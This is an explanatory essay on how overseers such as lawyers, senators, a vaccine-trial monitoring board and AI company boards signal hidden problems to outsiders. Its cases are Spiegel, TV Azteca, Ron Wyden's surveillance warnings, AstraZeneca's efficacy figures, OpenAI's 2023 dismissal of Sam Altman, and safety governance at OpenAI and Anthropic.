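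Kirkland had now reported the problem as high as it could, but it kept representing Spiegel. For the rest of 2002, it prepared notices to the SEC stating that Spiegel could not issue its accounts because it had broken the terms of its loans and was renegotiating them. Crimmins concluded that these notices were misleading and that Kirkland knew Spiegel was really withholding the accounts to avoid revealing KPMG's warning. Kirkland answered that Spiegel had disclosed the underlying financial problems, and that the notices were only meant to report a missed deadline. Investors learned of the warning in March 2003, when the SEC sued Spiegel for fraud and the company filed for bankruptcy.

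If the November 2002 proposal had been in force, Kirkland would probably have had to withdraw in the first days of June. It had told the client that the conduct was illegal, the directors had rejected its advice, and the violation was continuing. Investors were also buying shares without knowing that the auditor doubted the company's survival. The SEC would have received notice about nine months before it sued. Crimmins thought the SEC would have acted sooner and investors could then have made informed decisions.

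The SEC already knew that Spiegel's annual report was late and that Spiegel had defaulted on its loans, so Kirkland's resignation alone would have added only a general suspicion. If Kirkland had also disowned the notice of late filing, the SEC would have known to question the reason Spiegel gave for the delay, and Spiegel was hiding the real reason. But Kirkland maintained that the notices were not misleading, so it might have resigned without disowning them.

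Spiegel could also have avoided the rule in at least two ways. It could have set up a compliance committee, which would have relieved Kirkland of the duty to withdraw and would have included at least one member of the audit committee that voted not to file. Or the directors could have asked White & Case for a formal opinion that the company had an arguable defence, and presented the opinion as an appropriate response.

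An early warning would not have saved the business. Spiegel feared that suppliers would stop selling to it on credit once they read KPMG's opinion, and a notice in June might have brought on the bankruptcy sooner. But a warning could have helped people who bought shares or supplied goods in the following nine months. The rule might have helped them most without any lawyer using it, because directors who could not easily spare their lawyers might have filed the report to keep them. After the Hamburg meeting, the German directors considered replacing Kirkland, but dropped the idea when American managers pointed out what it would cost to bring in a new firm in the middle of refinancing.

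Cramton and colleagues argue that Illinois rules already obliged Kirkland to resign and disown the notices. A Kirkland partner, Jack Levin, told the *Wall Street Journal* that no rule forces lawyers to resign when a client rejects their advice. That is true when the client's choice is lawful, but a lawyer may not keep assisting an unlawful one. If a leading firm could read its duties that way, the SEC's proposal would have mattered even where it repeated state law, because it named a recipient, set a deadline of one business day and brought in a regulator with the resources to enforce it.

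### The missing market evidence and TV Azteca

The SEC never adopted noisy withdrawal, so there are no market data on how investors would respond to it. The closest evidence comes from auditor resignations, and it is mixed. A lawyer's exit would do less direct damage than an auditor's, since a company can usually keep its stock exchange listing while it looks for new lawyers. A fall in the share price would therefore be a better guide to what investors had inferred from the exit.

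The closest real case involves TV Azteca, a Mexican broadcaster with shares listed in New York. According to the SEC (2005), its chairman, Ricardo Salinas Pliego, secretly co-owned a company that bought about $325 million of debt owed by a TV Azteca subsidiary, at a steep discount. Three months later, the subsidiary repaid the debt in full, and Salinas made $109 million. TV Azteca's American lawyers advised the company that it had to disclose his role. The company refused, and Salinas publicly denied any connection.

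The lawyers, from the firm Akin Gump, resigned in late 2003. They told the board they were acting in line with Section 307, and reserved the right to tell the SEC that they had withdrawn and why. The *New York Times* reported the dispute on 24 December. One director emailed Salinas that "The damage is done". On 9 January 2004, the company confirmed that Salinas indirectly owned half of the firm that had bought the debt.

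By the end of the next trading day, TV Azteca's securities had fallen more than 14.9%, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse's summary of a shareholder lawsuit. The warning was well founded. The SEC sued a year later. In a 2006 settlement, Salinas and the former chief executive, Pedro Padilla, agreed not to serve as officers or directors of an American public company for five years, with limited exceptions. Padilla also agreed to pay a $1 million penalty, according to the SEC.

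The 14.9% fall measures how investors reacted to the company's admission, once they had the facts, and not to the resignation. It also includes whatever the wider market did that day. The case was not a pure noisy withdrawal, because the lawyers explained themselves to the board and the public heard about the dispute from a newspaper. Without the press report, the lawyers' letter might have stayed with the board, and whether the SEC heard about it would have depended on the lawyers using a permission that their profession almost never uses.

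## Warnings from secret information about a surveillance law and a vaccine trial

Auditors, directors and lawyers mostly warn outsiders by leaving, which also ends their access to whatever worried them. Two US senators and the board monitoring a vaccine trial spoke up and stayed in their posts. Much of what they knew later became public, so readers can compare their warnings with the facts.

### What two senators could say about the Patriot Act

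Ron Wyden of Oregon and Mark Udall of Colorado sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the US spy agencies and sees classified material. In May 2011, Congress was about to give a four-year extension to parts of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the September 2001 attacks. Section 215 of the act let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation.

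On 26 May, Wyden told the Senate that once Americans learned how their government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". He said it was almost as if there were two Patriot Acts, and that many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered. He did not say what the interpretation was or what the agencies were doing under it. He described several older secret programmes that had caused an outcry, but said he was not claiming that any were still running. His office published the full speech in *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made* (2011).

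Spencer Ackerman, a reporter who interviewed Wyden at the time, recalls the episode in Forever Wars' *Ron Wyden Only Talks Like This*. By Ackerman's account, saying more would have broken the law, and Wyden would have lost at least his committee seat. (The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for speeches on the Senate floor, but the Senate can still punish them.) Wyden talked about the law instead of the activity, so he could reveal that the official reading differed from the public one without revealing what the agencies collected. When Ackerman asked about Section 215, Wyden replied that he was "extremely interested in reforming" that part of the act.

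The senators also proposed an amendment that would have required the attorney general to publish the official interpretation without describing any particular programme. Its text mentioned a secret report the intelligence committees had received on 2 February 2011. emptywheel's *Wyden and Udall Want Obama to Admit to Secret Collection Program* (2011) inferred from this that the government was running a collection programme based on a very strained reading of the law. The senators withdrew the amendment when the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, promised a hearing. She said they were raising "a serious and important point" but did not commit to supporting any change, according to Congressional Record's *Senate Colloquy on Secret Law* (2011). Congress passed the extension that day.

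### Two years of guessing

The Justice Department would not comment on a secret interpretation. It referred Ackerman to earlier testimony, where an official had listed modest-sounding material such as driver's licence, hotel and car-rental records. But Udall warned of "unfettered" access to bulk data such as a phone company's records. Ackerman's original article, reproduced in Infowarrior's *There’s a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, reports that one outside critic told him the secret interpretation probably involved a "communication-records dragnet".

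That guess was very close. Attentive readers could work out within days what the warning meant, but they could not prove it, and newspapers had little to print. Ackerman recalls that it was hard to sell editors a story that amounted to a senator saying something bad was going on.

In September 2011, Senators Wyden and Udall wrote to the attorney general to dispute the Justice Department's denials that it relied on "secret law". Techdirt's *Senators Wyden & Udall To DOJ* (2011) quotes their prediction that Americans would inevitably find out, and that an open debate before then would do less damage to confidence in the agencies.

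In March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Three months later, documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice explains in Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) that the government had decided every American's phone records were "relevant" to specific foreign intelligence investigations.

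The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme and reported in January 2014. Three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it. The board also found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

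Wyden and Udall were therefore right that the government had a secret interpretation that went well beyond what the public understood. Its legality was more debatable, since a secret court had approved it and two members of the review board disagreed with the majority. Their prediction of public anger was only partly right. In a Pew Research Center poll taken days after the leak, 56% of Americans said that tracking phone records was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism.

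### Wyden's later warnings

Udall lost his seat in 2014. Wyden is still on the committee and has given so many cryptic warnings that people call them "the Wyden siren", as The Intercept (2026) reports. Many concern Section 702 of another law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. This collection also picks up many Americans' messages. The table draws on Forever Wars, Wyden's own statements and two Techdirt articles that praise his record, *The Wyden Siren* and *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again*.

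| Date | What Wyden warned about | What the public has learned since |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A secret reading of the Patriot Act | Leaks confirmed it in 2013 |
| 2012 | Surveillance under Section 702 that had violated the Constitution at least once | The government published the court ruling in 2013 |
| 2015 | A secret Justice Department opinion that mattered to a cybersecurity bill | Techdirt names no later disclosure |
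| 2017 | An evasive official answer to his question about Section 702 | Techdirt names no later disclosure |
| 2022 | Bulk collection of Americans' data by the CIA | The kind of data is still unclear |
| 2024 | A new provision that could force many more people to help with surveillance | The official reading is still secret |
| February 2026 | "Deep concerns about CIA activities" | Nothing |
| March 2026 | A secret reading of Section 702 | Nothing |
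| April 2026 | Serious violations described in a secret court opinion | The general subject, but not the opinion |

The February 2026 warning was the vaguest. It was a public letter telling the CIA's director that Wyden had sent him a classified one. Common Dreams reported that a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the committee's vice chair, said Warner shared many of the concerns and had raised them with the director. His support is useful because he also has access to secret information.

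After the first two warnings, the one about the court opinion of 17 March 2026 has the most outside support. According to Mother Jones, the judge found compliance problems with "filtering tools" that agencies use to narrow Section 702 data in a way that evades oversight. Some reporters confused this opinion with the secret legal reading that Wyden had warned about a week earlier, an easy mistake when a senator cannot name either secret.

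Wyden told the public only that there was a problem, but he gave members of Congress the details in two classified letters. One described the secret interpretation and was available to House members in a secure office. The other described the court's findings to senators. Wyden (2026) urged his colleagues and their cleared staff to read the second letter before voting on whether to renew Section 702.

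### How far a record should count

Nobody has shown any of the nine warnings in the table to be false. Two have clear public confirmation, and most of the others are unresolved. These results don't fully support the praise for Wyden's record. Goitein says that he "does not cry wolf", Ackerman calls his record "unblemished", and Techdirt calls it "essentially perfect".

A listener who starts with no idea how reliable Wyden is might treat every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n warnings that all proved right, that listener should put the chance that the next is right at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 75% after two confirmed warnings and about 91% after nine. This starting point is probably too sceptical for a senator who has read the documents, but counting unresolved warnings as successes still exaggerates the evidence.

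Techdirt also credits Wyden with exposing immigration officials' bulk collection of financial records and the government's demands for phone notification data. Wyden told the public what he had found in these cases, so they are better evidence of his honesty and thoroughness than of how serious a problem is when he cannot describe it.

The public might also never learn of a false alarm from Wyden, because the proof that nothing was wrong would be classified. If the secret interpretation of Section 702 were harmless, the government could embarrass him by publishing it, but administrations of both parties have declined to declassify it. Their refusal is modest evidence in his favour. But the agencies have a legitimate reason to keep even a harmless interpretation secret, since publishing it might reveal how they gather intelligence.

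A good record can also lead listeners to read more into a warning than the sender said. In 2011, Wyden predicted that the interpretation itself would stun people. In March 2026, he said Americans would be stunned "that it took so long" to declassify the matter and that Congress had debated without enough information. But Techdirt ran a headline saying that people would be stunned by what the NSA was doing. Ackerman suggests that the vaguer Wyden is, the worse things are. But Wyden may be vaguer simply because more of the subject is classified, and nobody has been able to check his vaguest warnings.

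### The monitoring board and AstraZeneca's 79%

In a typical vaccine trial, neither the participants nor their doctors know who received the vaccine and who received a placebo. If early results got out, participants might drop out or take different risks, and the company might be tempted to adjust the trial. Independent experts on a data and safety monitoring board still have to check each group's results as they come in, in case the vaccine is harming people or works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving others a placebo. The board normally advises the company in private.

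About a dozen experts served on the board for AstraZeneca's US trial, and the same board oversaw trials by other COVID-19 vaccine makers, according to Time. The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* reports that these experts had seen AstraZeneca's full results for months, before the company had access.

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine reduced cases of symptomatic COVID-19 by 79%. But at meetings in February and March, the board had seen figures of 69% to 74%. It had advised the company to include them in its press release, according to National Geographic.

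That evening, the board wrote to AstraZeneca and to two US government bodies, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), led by Anthony Fauci. In the letter, the board accused the company of choosing the result that was "most favorable for the study as opposed to the most recent and most complete".

The board did not publish the letter. NIAID put out a short statement after midnight, which American Pharmaceutical Review's *NIH Releases Statement on AstraZeneca Vaccine* reproduces. NIAID said the board was concerned that AstraZeneca "may have included outdated information", which "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data". NIAID urged the company to publish up-to-date figures as quickly as possible but gave none. *The Washington Post* then obtained the letter, and the public learned the board's range for the vaccine's efficacy.

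AstraZeneca replied on Tuesday that the 79% came from a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February. It promised newer results within 48 hours, and on 25 March it announced a revised figure of 76%. *After dramatic rebuke, AstraZeneca lowers vaccine efficacy estimate* (2021) said in its headline that the estimate had fallen "a little". The revised figure's margin of error, 68% to 82%, covered both the original claim and the board's whole range. The full results, published that September in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave 74%, the top of the board's range.

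The board was right that newer data would lower the figure. It is less clear whether AstraZeneca did anything wrong. Stephen Evans, a professor at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, pointed out that the company might be justified in using the earlier data if the trial's protocol had set that cut-off in advance. But the company knew the board wanted the lower figures included, and it left them out.

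### Whether the rebuke damaged trust

Evans called the public disagreement "unprecedented" and thought the board might have exceeded its role, which is mainly to protect trial participants. Peter English, another expert quoted in Health Desk's *NIAID statement on the DSMB expressing concern about information released by AstraZeneca* (2021), called the vague statement "shamefully bad communication" that left room for speculation and might discourage people from getting vaccinated. In Technology Networks' *An Unforced Error*, he said this was "how malicious gossip starts".

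Fauci called AstraZeneca's press release an unforced error, because the company had created doubt for no reason about a vaccine that was probably very good. He also said that NIAID could not stay silent once it had seen the letter, since people might later accuse it of a cover-up. NIAID had its own credibility to protect, because its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health, had also announced the 79% figure on Monday (Collins, *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine*). The board made a similar argument in its letter, writing that decisions like AstraZeneca's "erode public trust in the scientific process".

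English's criticism applies more to the wording of the midnight statement than to the decision to issue it. Readers could not tell from it whether the vaccine's true efficacy was 74% or 40%. NIAID could have said that newer data put efficacy a few percentage points lower and that the board had raised no safety concern. That would have meant releasing a confidential range, but AstraZeneca had already announced the trial's results in a form that the board thought misleading.

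It is hard to say how much the rebuke itself damaged trust. More than a dozen European countries had paused the vaccine that month over reports of rare blood clots, which would have worried people far more than a difference of a few points in efficacy. US regulators never authorised the vaccine, so any effect on vaccination was mostly abroad. The objection carried weight partly because such boards almost never object publicly, so it was unlikely to be a routine complaint.

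### Three days and two years

The board objected to AstraZeneca's announcement, and the company published its revised figure three days after making it. The Patriot Act warning was confirmed only after two years, and only because someone broke the law.

The board objected to a specific number in a public press release. AstraZeneca had the data to correct it and a strong reason to do so, because US regulators would examine the full results before authorising the vaccine. The company also committed to a deadline. In 2011, Wyden and Udall warned about an interpretation that they could not identify. Only the government could confirm it, and the government had no deadline and good reason to wait.

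Wyden came closest to the board's method when he questioned Clapper. He could not reveal the phone records programme himself, so he asked an official to make a public statement about it. Clapper's answer was specific enough that the documents contradicted it as soon as they leaked.

The 2026 court opinion shows that a deadline achieves little if the party that has to meet it does not want to. The committee's chair and vice chair told the government in late April that they expected the opinion to be public within 15 days, according to Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. The government did not release it. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reports that a legal limit of 180 days then expired on 13 September. The opinion was still secret on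 24 November, when the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it. By then, the statute behind Section 702 had lapsed, and the programme was continuing under the same court order.

An AI company's safety committee could borrow the monitoring board's approach if the company had published a specific claim. Without explaining how the test worked, the committee could say that a particular test result in the company's safety report was out of date and ask for the latest one by a set date. An outside reviewer with access could confirm the correction. If the company had published nothing about the danger, the committee would be closer to Wyden's position in 2011. It would do better to give the details to officials with security clearance, as he later did with his classified letters, than to rely on the public to guess correctly.

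## OpenAI's board and the dismissal it did not explain

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of a lack of candour but giving no examples. Within five days he was back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The vaccine trial's monitoring board, by contrast, had objected to a specific figure, and AstraZeneca corrected it within days.

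### What the board was allowed to do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. The nonprofit's board still governed everything, including the business that sold ChatGPT. Its independent directors held no shares, which was meant to let them put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could vote them out for doing so. Few oversight bodies have had so much formal power over the organisation they oversaw.

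### From Friday to Wednesday

Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video meeting on Friday 17 November. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had found he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. The directors did not say what he had concealed or misstated. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition".

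Almost nobody knew in advance that the board would dismiss Altman. Murati learned of the decision the night before, and Microsoft heard shortly before the public did. Brockman, who chaired the board, knew nothing about it, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024). The directors removed him as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day.

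On Saturday, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. The memo ruled out the most alarming explanations but left staff wondering why the board had acted so drastically.

By Sunday night, talks about bringing Altman back had failed, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Shear wrote publicly that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Bloomberg reported that he, too, was asking the directors for evidence and might leave if they could not document their reasons.

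On Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman jobs running a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They complained that the directors had acted incompetently and, despite many requests, had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

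The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive but did not yet rejoin the board. D'Angelo kept his seat and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former joint head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) attributes the reversal to the staff revolt and "huge pressure from investors".

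### Why the directors said so little

The directors have explained their secrecy before the dismissal more fully than their silence after it. Toner told the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans, so they told hardly anyone except their lawyers. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had sent a long memo he compiled on Altman's conduct only to the three outside directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

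That explains why Microsoft and the staff had no warning, but once Altman was out, the board had no plan left to protect. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that the directors felt they could not reveal that Murati had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. They were also relying on her to keep the staff calm, but by Monday she was supporting the revolt.

Protecting a source is a good reason to withhold some evidence, but two of the examples Toner gave on the podcast came from the directors' own experience. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund with the company's name. The directors could have published either example on the first day without exposing Murati. Publishing would have started an argument, since Altman said he disagreed with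 Toner's recollection of events, but other people could have checked the disputed facts.

### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. They finished in March 2024.

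WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, and that the 17 November announcement accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers or business partners.

The lawyers were more critical of how the directors had carried out the dismissal. They found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

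OpenAI published only a summary of a few paragraphs. As Gerut noted at the time, the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. It also left open whether Altman had misled anyone. The finding that the directors' statement accurately described their reasons shows only that they reported their thinking honestly. A chief executive's conduct can also justify dismissal without requiring it.

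The review has some of the same weaknesses as the one that cleared Super Micro's management. Its clients owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, and they alone decided what to publish. On the day the summary came out, the board declared full confidence in Altman and reinstated him as a director. In a public reply, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

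Outsiders therefore learned in March 2024 that the directors had been sincere, and that a board with access to the evidence wanted to keep Altman anyway. Outsiders still could not judge the evidence themselves.

### What came out in court

Much more became public through a lawsuit to which the board was not a party. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman and the company, claiming they had abandoned its charitable mission. Shortly before the 2026 trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of depositions by most of the main figures in the dismissal.

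McCauley gave the clearest account of the board's case in her recorded testimony. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described three kinds of concern about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. She said his behaviour caused "repeated crisis events" and described a culture in which others copied his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

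Murati, who had not been on the board, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her (*Khaleej Times*, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

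This makes it hard to believe that the board invented its complaint or acted on a sudden quarrel. Murati's evidence is particularly useful because she had wanted Altman to return in 2023, so she was not defending her own decision. But Sutskever's memo drew heavily on material from her, so their accounts are not independent. Musk's lawyers also had an interest in presenting Altman as untrustworthy, and called witnesses who would support that.

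KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission and its turn to profit. The court did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss him.

### Whether silence brought the board down

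By the standard set out at the start, the directors had legitimate authority for the dismissal, since even WilmerHale found it within their powers. But they lost the cooperation of people whose consent they needed in practice. A common explanation is that they lost it because they did not give their reasons.

The staff letter and Shear's reported demands support this. The people running the company asked for specifics over several days, got none that satisfied them, and gave this as one reason for siding with Altman. Staff heard a detailed grievance from Altman's side but only a single sentence from the board. The Mendocino Voice reports that the directors were hearing at the time that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

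But Murati and Sutskever knew more about the evidence than almost anyone, and both signed the letter. A fuller public explanation would have told them little new. Sutskever said he had never intended to harm OpenAI and wanted to reunite it, which suggests he changed his mind because the company was falling apart.

Boards also often dismiss chief executives without giving reasons, and their staff rarely threaten to leave together. OpenAI's directors accused Altman of dishonesty and then would not support the accusation, which may have worked out worse for them than a bland statement would have. "We have decided on new leadership" would have given staff less to dispute, because it would not have led them to ask what Altman had lied about.

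Money may also explain why employees signed the letter threatening to resign. They were about to sell shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a lot of money. Microsoft had also offered jobs to everyone who left, which made the threat fairly safe. The letter doesn't mention the shares, but that is weak evidence against this motive because few people would admit to it in an open letter.

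The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because employees who thought the board might be right could still have signed if they feared for their shares or did not want to stand apart from colleagues. About 95% of employees signed. If 98% of those who thought the board was wrong signed, along with 85% of those who thought it might be right, then about 77% of employees thought the board was wrong. If 94% of the second group signed, only 25% of employees thought the board was wrong. Nobody knows what share of the second group actually signed.

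Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman even though he held about $4 billion in vested shares, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026). He risked more than almost any signatory, so by Spence's argument his vote was a strong sign that he was sincerely worried. When he reversed his position three days later, the board lost much of the credibility his vote had given it.

The directors had also prepared badly. They had not secured a successor who would stand by the decision. Murati, their choice of interim chief executive, was keeping Altman informed during the crisis. In a text exchange shown at the trial, he asked her whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). The directors also had not won Microsoft's support beforehand, though it supplied OpenAI's money and computing power. Sutskever said in his deposition that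 he had not expected employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

After the weekend, Microsoft's support for Altman probably made the most difference. A speaker quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* called Microsoft instrumental both in reinstating Altman and in choosing the new board. Once Nadella had offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees, the directors could keep Altman out only by accepting the loss of almost all the staff, and a persuasive explanation on Monday would have come too late to change that.

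An explanation might still have helped on Friday, when Microsoft had not yet made its offer and executives were asking for reasons but had not publicly taken sides. The directors could have gained some time by privately giving Murati, Lightcap and Nadella two or three examples they could check. It is impossible to know whether that would have been enough, and the evidence from Murati and Sutskever suggests it might not have been. Silence seems to have made the board's weak position worse. A board with a willing successor and Microsoft's support could probably have said just as little and survived.

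### A complaint about candour

OpenAI's directors withheld their reasons mostly to protect a colleague and their own legal position, and they could have safely disclosed some of what they knew. They did not claim to know of a secret hazard, so their experience is an imperfect guide for a committee that does.

The OpenAI directors' complaint most resembles EY's about Super Micro, because both the directors and EY had stopped trusting what management told them. When a departing auditor makes such a complaint, a filing is compulsory. OpenAI's directors had no equivalent form to fill in, and their phrase "not consistently candid" had no settled meaning, so it could have referred to anything from fraud to office politics.

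The complaint also had more to do with safety than the company's statements suggested. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so it could not tell how well they were working. At the trial, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, assumed the allegation was true and testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

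WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason for the dismissal can be correct even if Toner is right. The directors could have worried that they would not be told promptly about a dangerous product, even if they didn't think any existing product was dangerous. Saying that the dismissal was not about safety reassured people about OpenAI's models, but it didn't address whether the board could check them.

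### What OpenAI's safety committee can do now

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured again, turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for commitments.

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule. When directors of the business decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders'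 profits.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board and cannot sit on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This access addresses part of the 2023 directors' complaint, because the chair no longer depends only on what the chief executive chooses to pass on. He would still receive false information if management gave it to the whole board.

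At the time of the restructuring, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Most members of the committee that could stop a release were therefore also directors of the company that wanted to sell the model. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the plan, and its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

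None of the commitments requires the safety committee to tell the public that it has halted a release. Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company must publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum does not require similar meetings with the safety committee, the body most likely to have something to report.

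OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the safety committee's authority, such as by removing its power to halt a release. But OpenAI does not have to tell anyone outside the company when the committee uses that power. Staff could explain a missed launch date as an engineering delay, and outsiders would not notice a halt to a model that OpenAI had never announced.

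The attorney general can use the quarterly meetings to ask whether the committee has intervened. The meetings have an agreed agenda, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. Nobody outside OpenAI had this opportunity in 2023. But it only helps if the official thinks to ask and OpenAI counts a halted release as information it must provide.

### What Anthropic's trust can do

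The main outside check on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but generally has no other vote.

The trust can't halt a release itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. That power belongs to the board, which directs management as in any Delaware company. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly, by replacing the directors who make them.

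Even this indirect route has an obstacle. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and a vehicle owned by the seven co-founders normally decides the other three. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch article, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to a vote of employees. The committee can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct.

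If the founders' three directors opposed a halt, the trust's side would need all four of its directors to support it. The employees could therefore have the final say over the seat that decides a four-to-three vote. OpenAI's employees used a letter to defeat a board they had no formal power over, whereas Anthropic's would have a ballot. Many of them would own shares whose price could fall if a release stopped, but unlike distant shareholders, they might also know enough about the danger to vote for the halt.

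Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds partly support his view. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and notes that one seat is empty. They may be good at choosing directors, but they would need expert help to judge a disputed test result.

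The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain key company actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It has no matching duty to inform anyone else. In early October 2026, loops wrote in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public and that the trust did not have to make public filings about it.

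Nobody has seen the trust remove a director over a safety dispute, so any judgment of its power rests on documents. OpenAI's directors also had ample formal power. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

### Which exits a lab would have to report

Anthropic now has to file Form 8-K because its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). If a director resigned over a disagreement about a release, Item 5.02(a) of the form would normally require Anthropic to describe the dispute.

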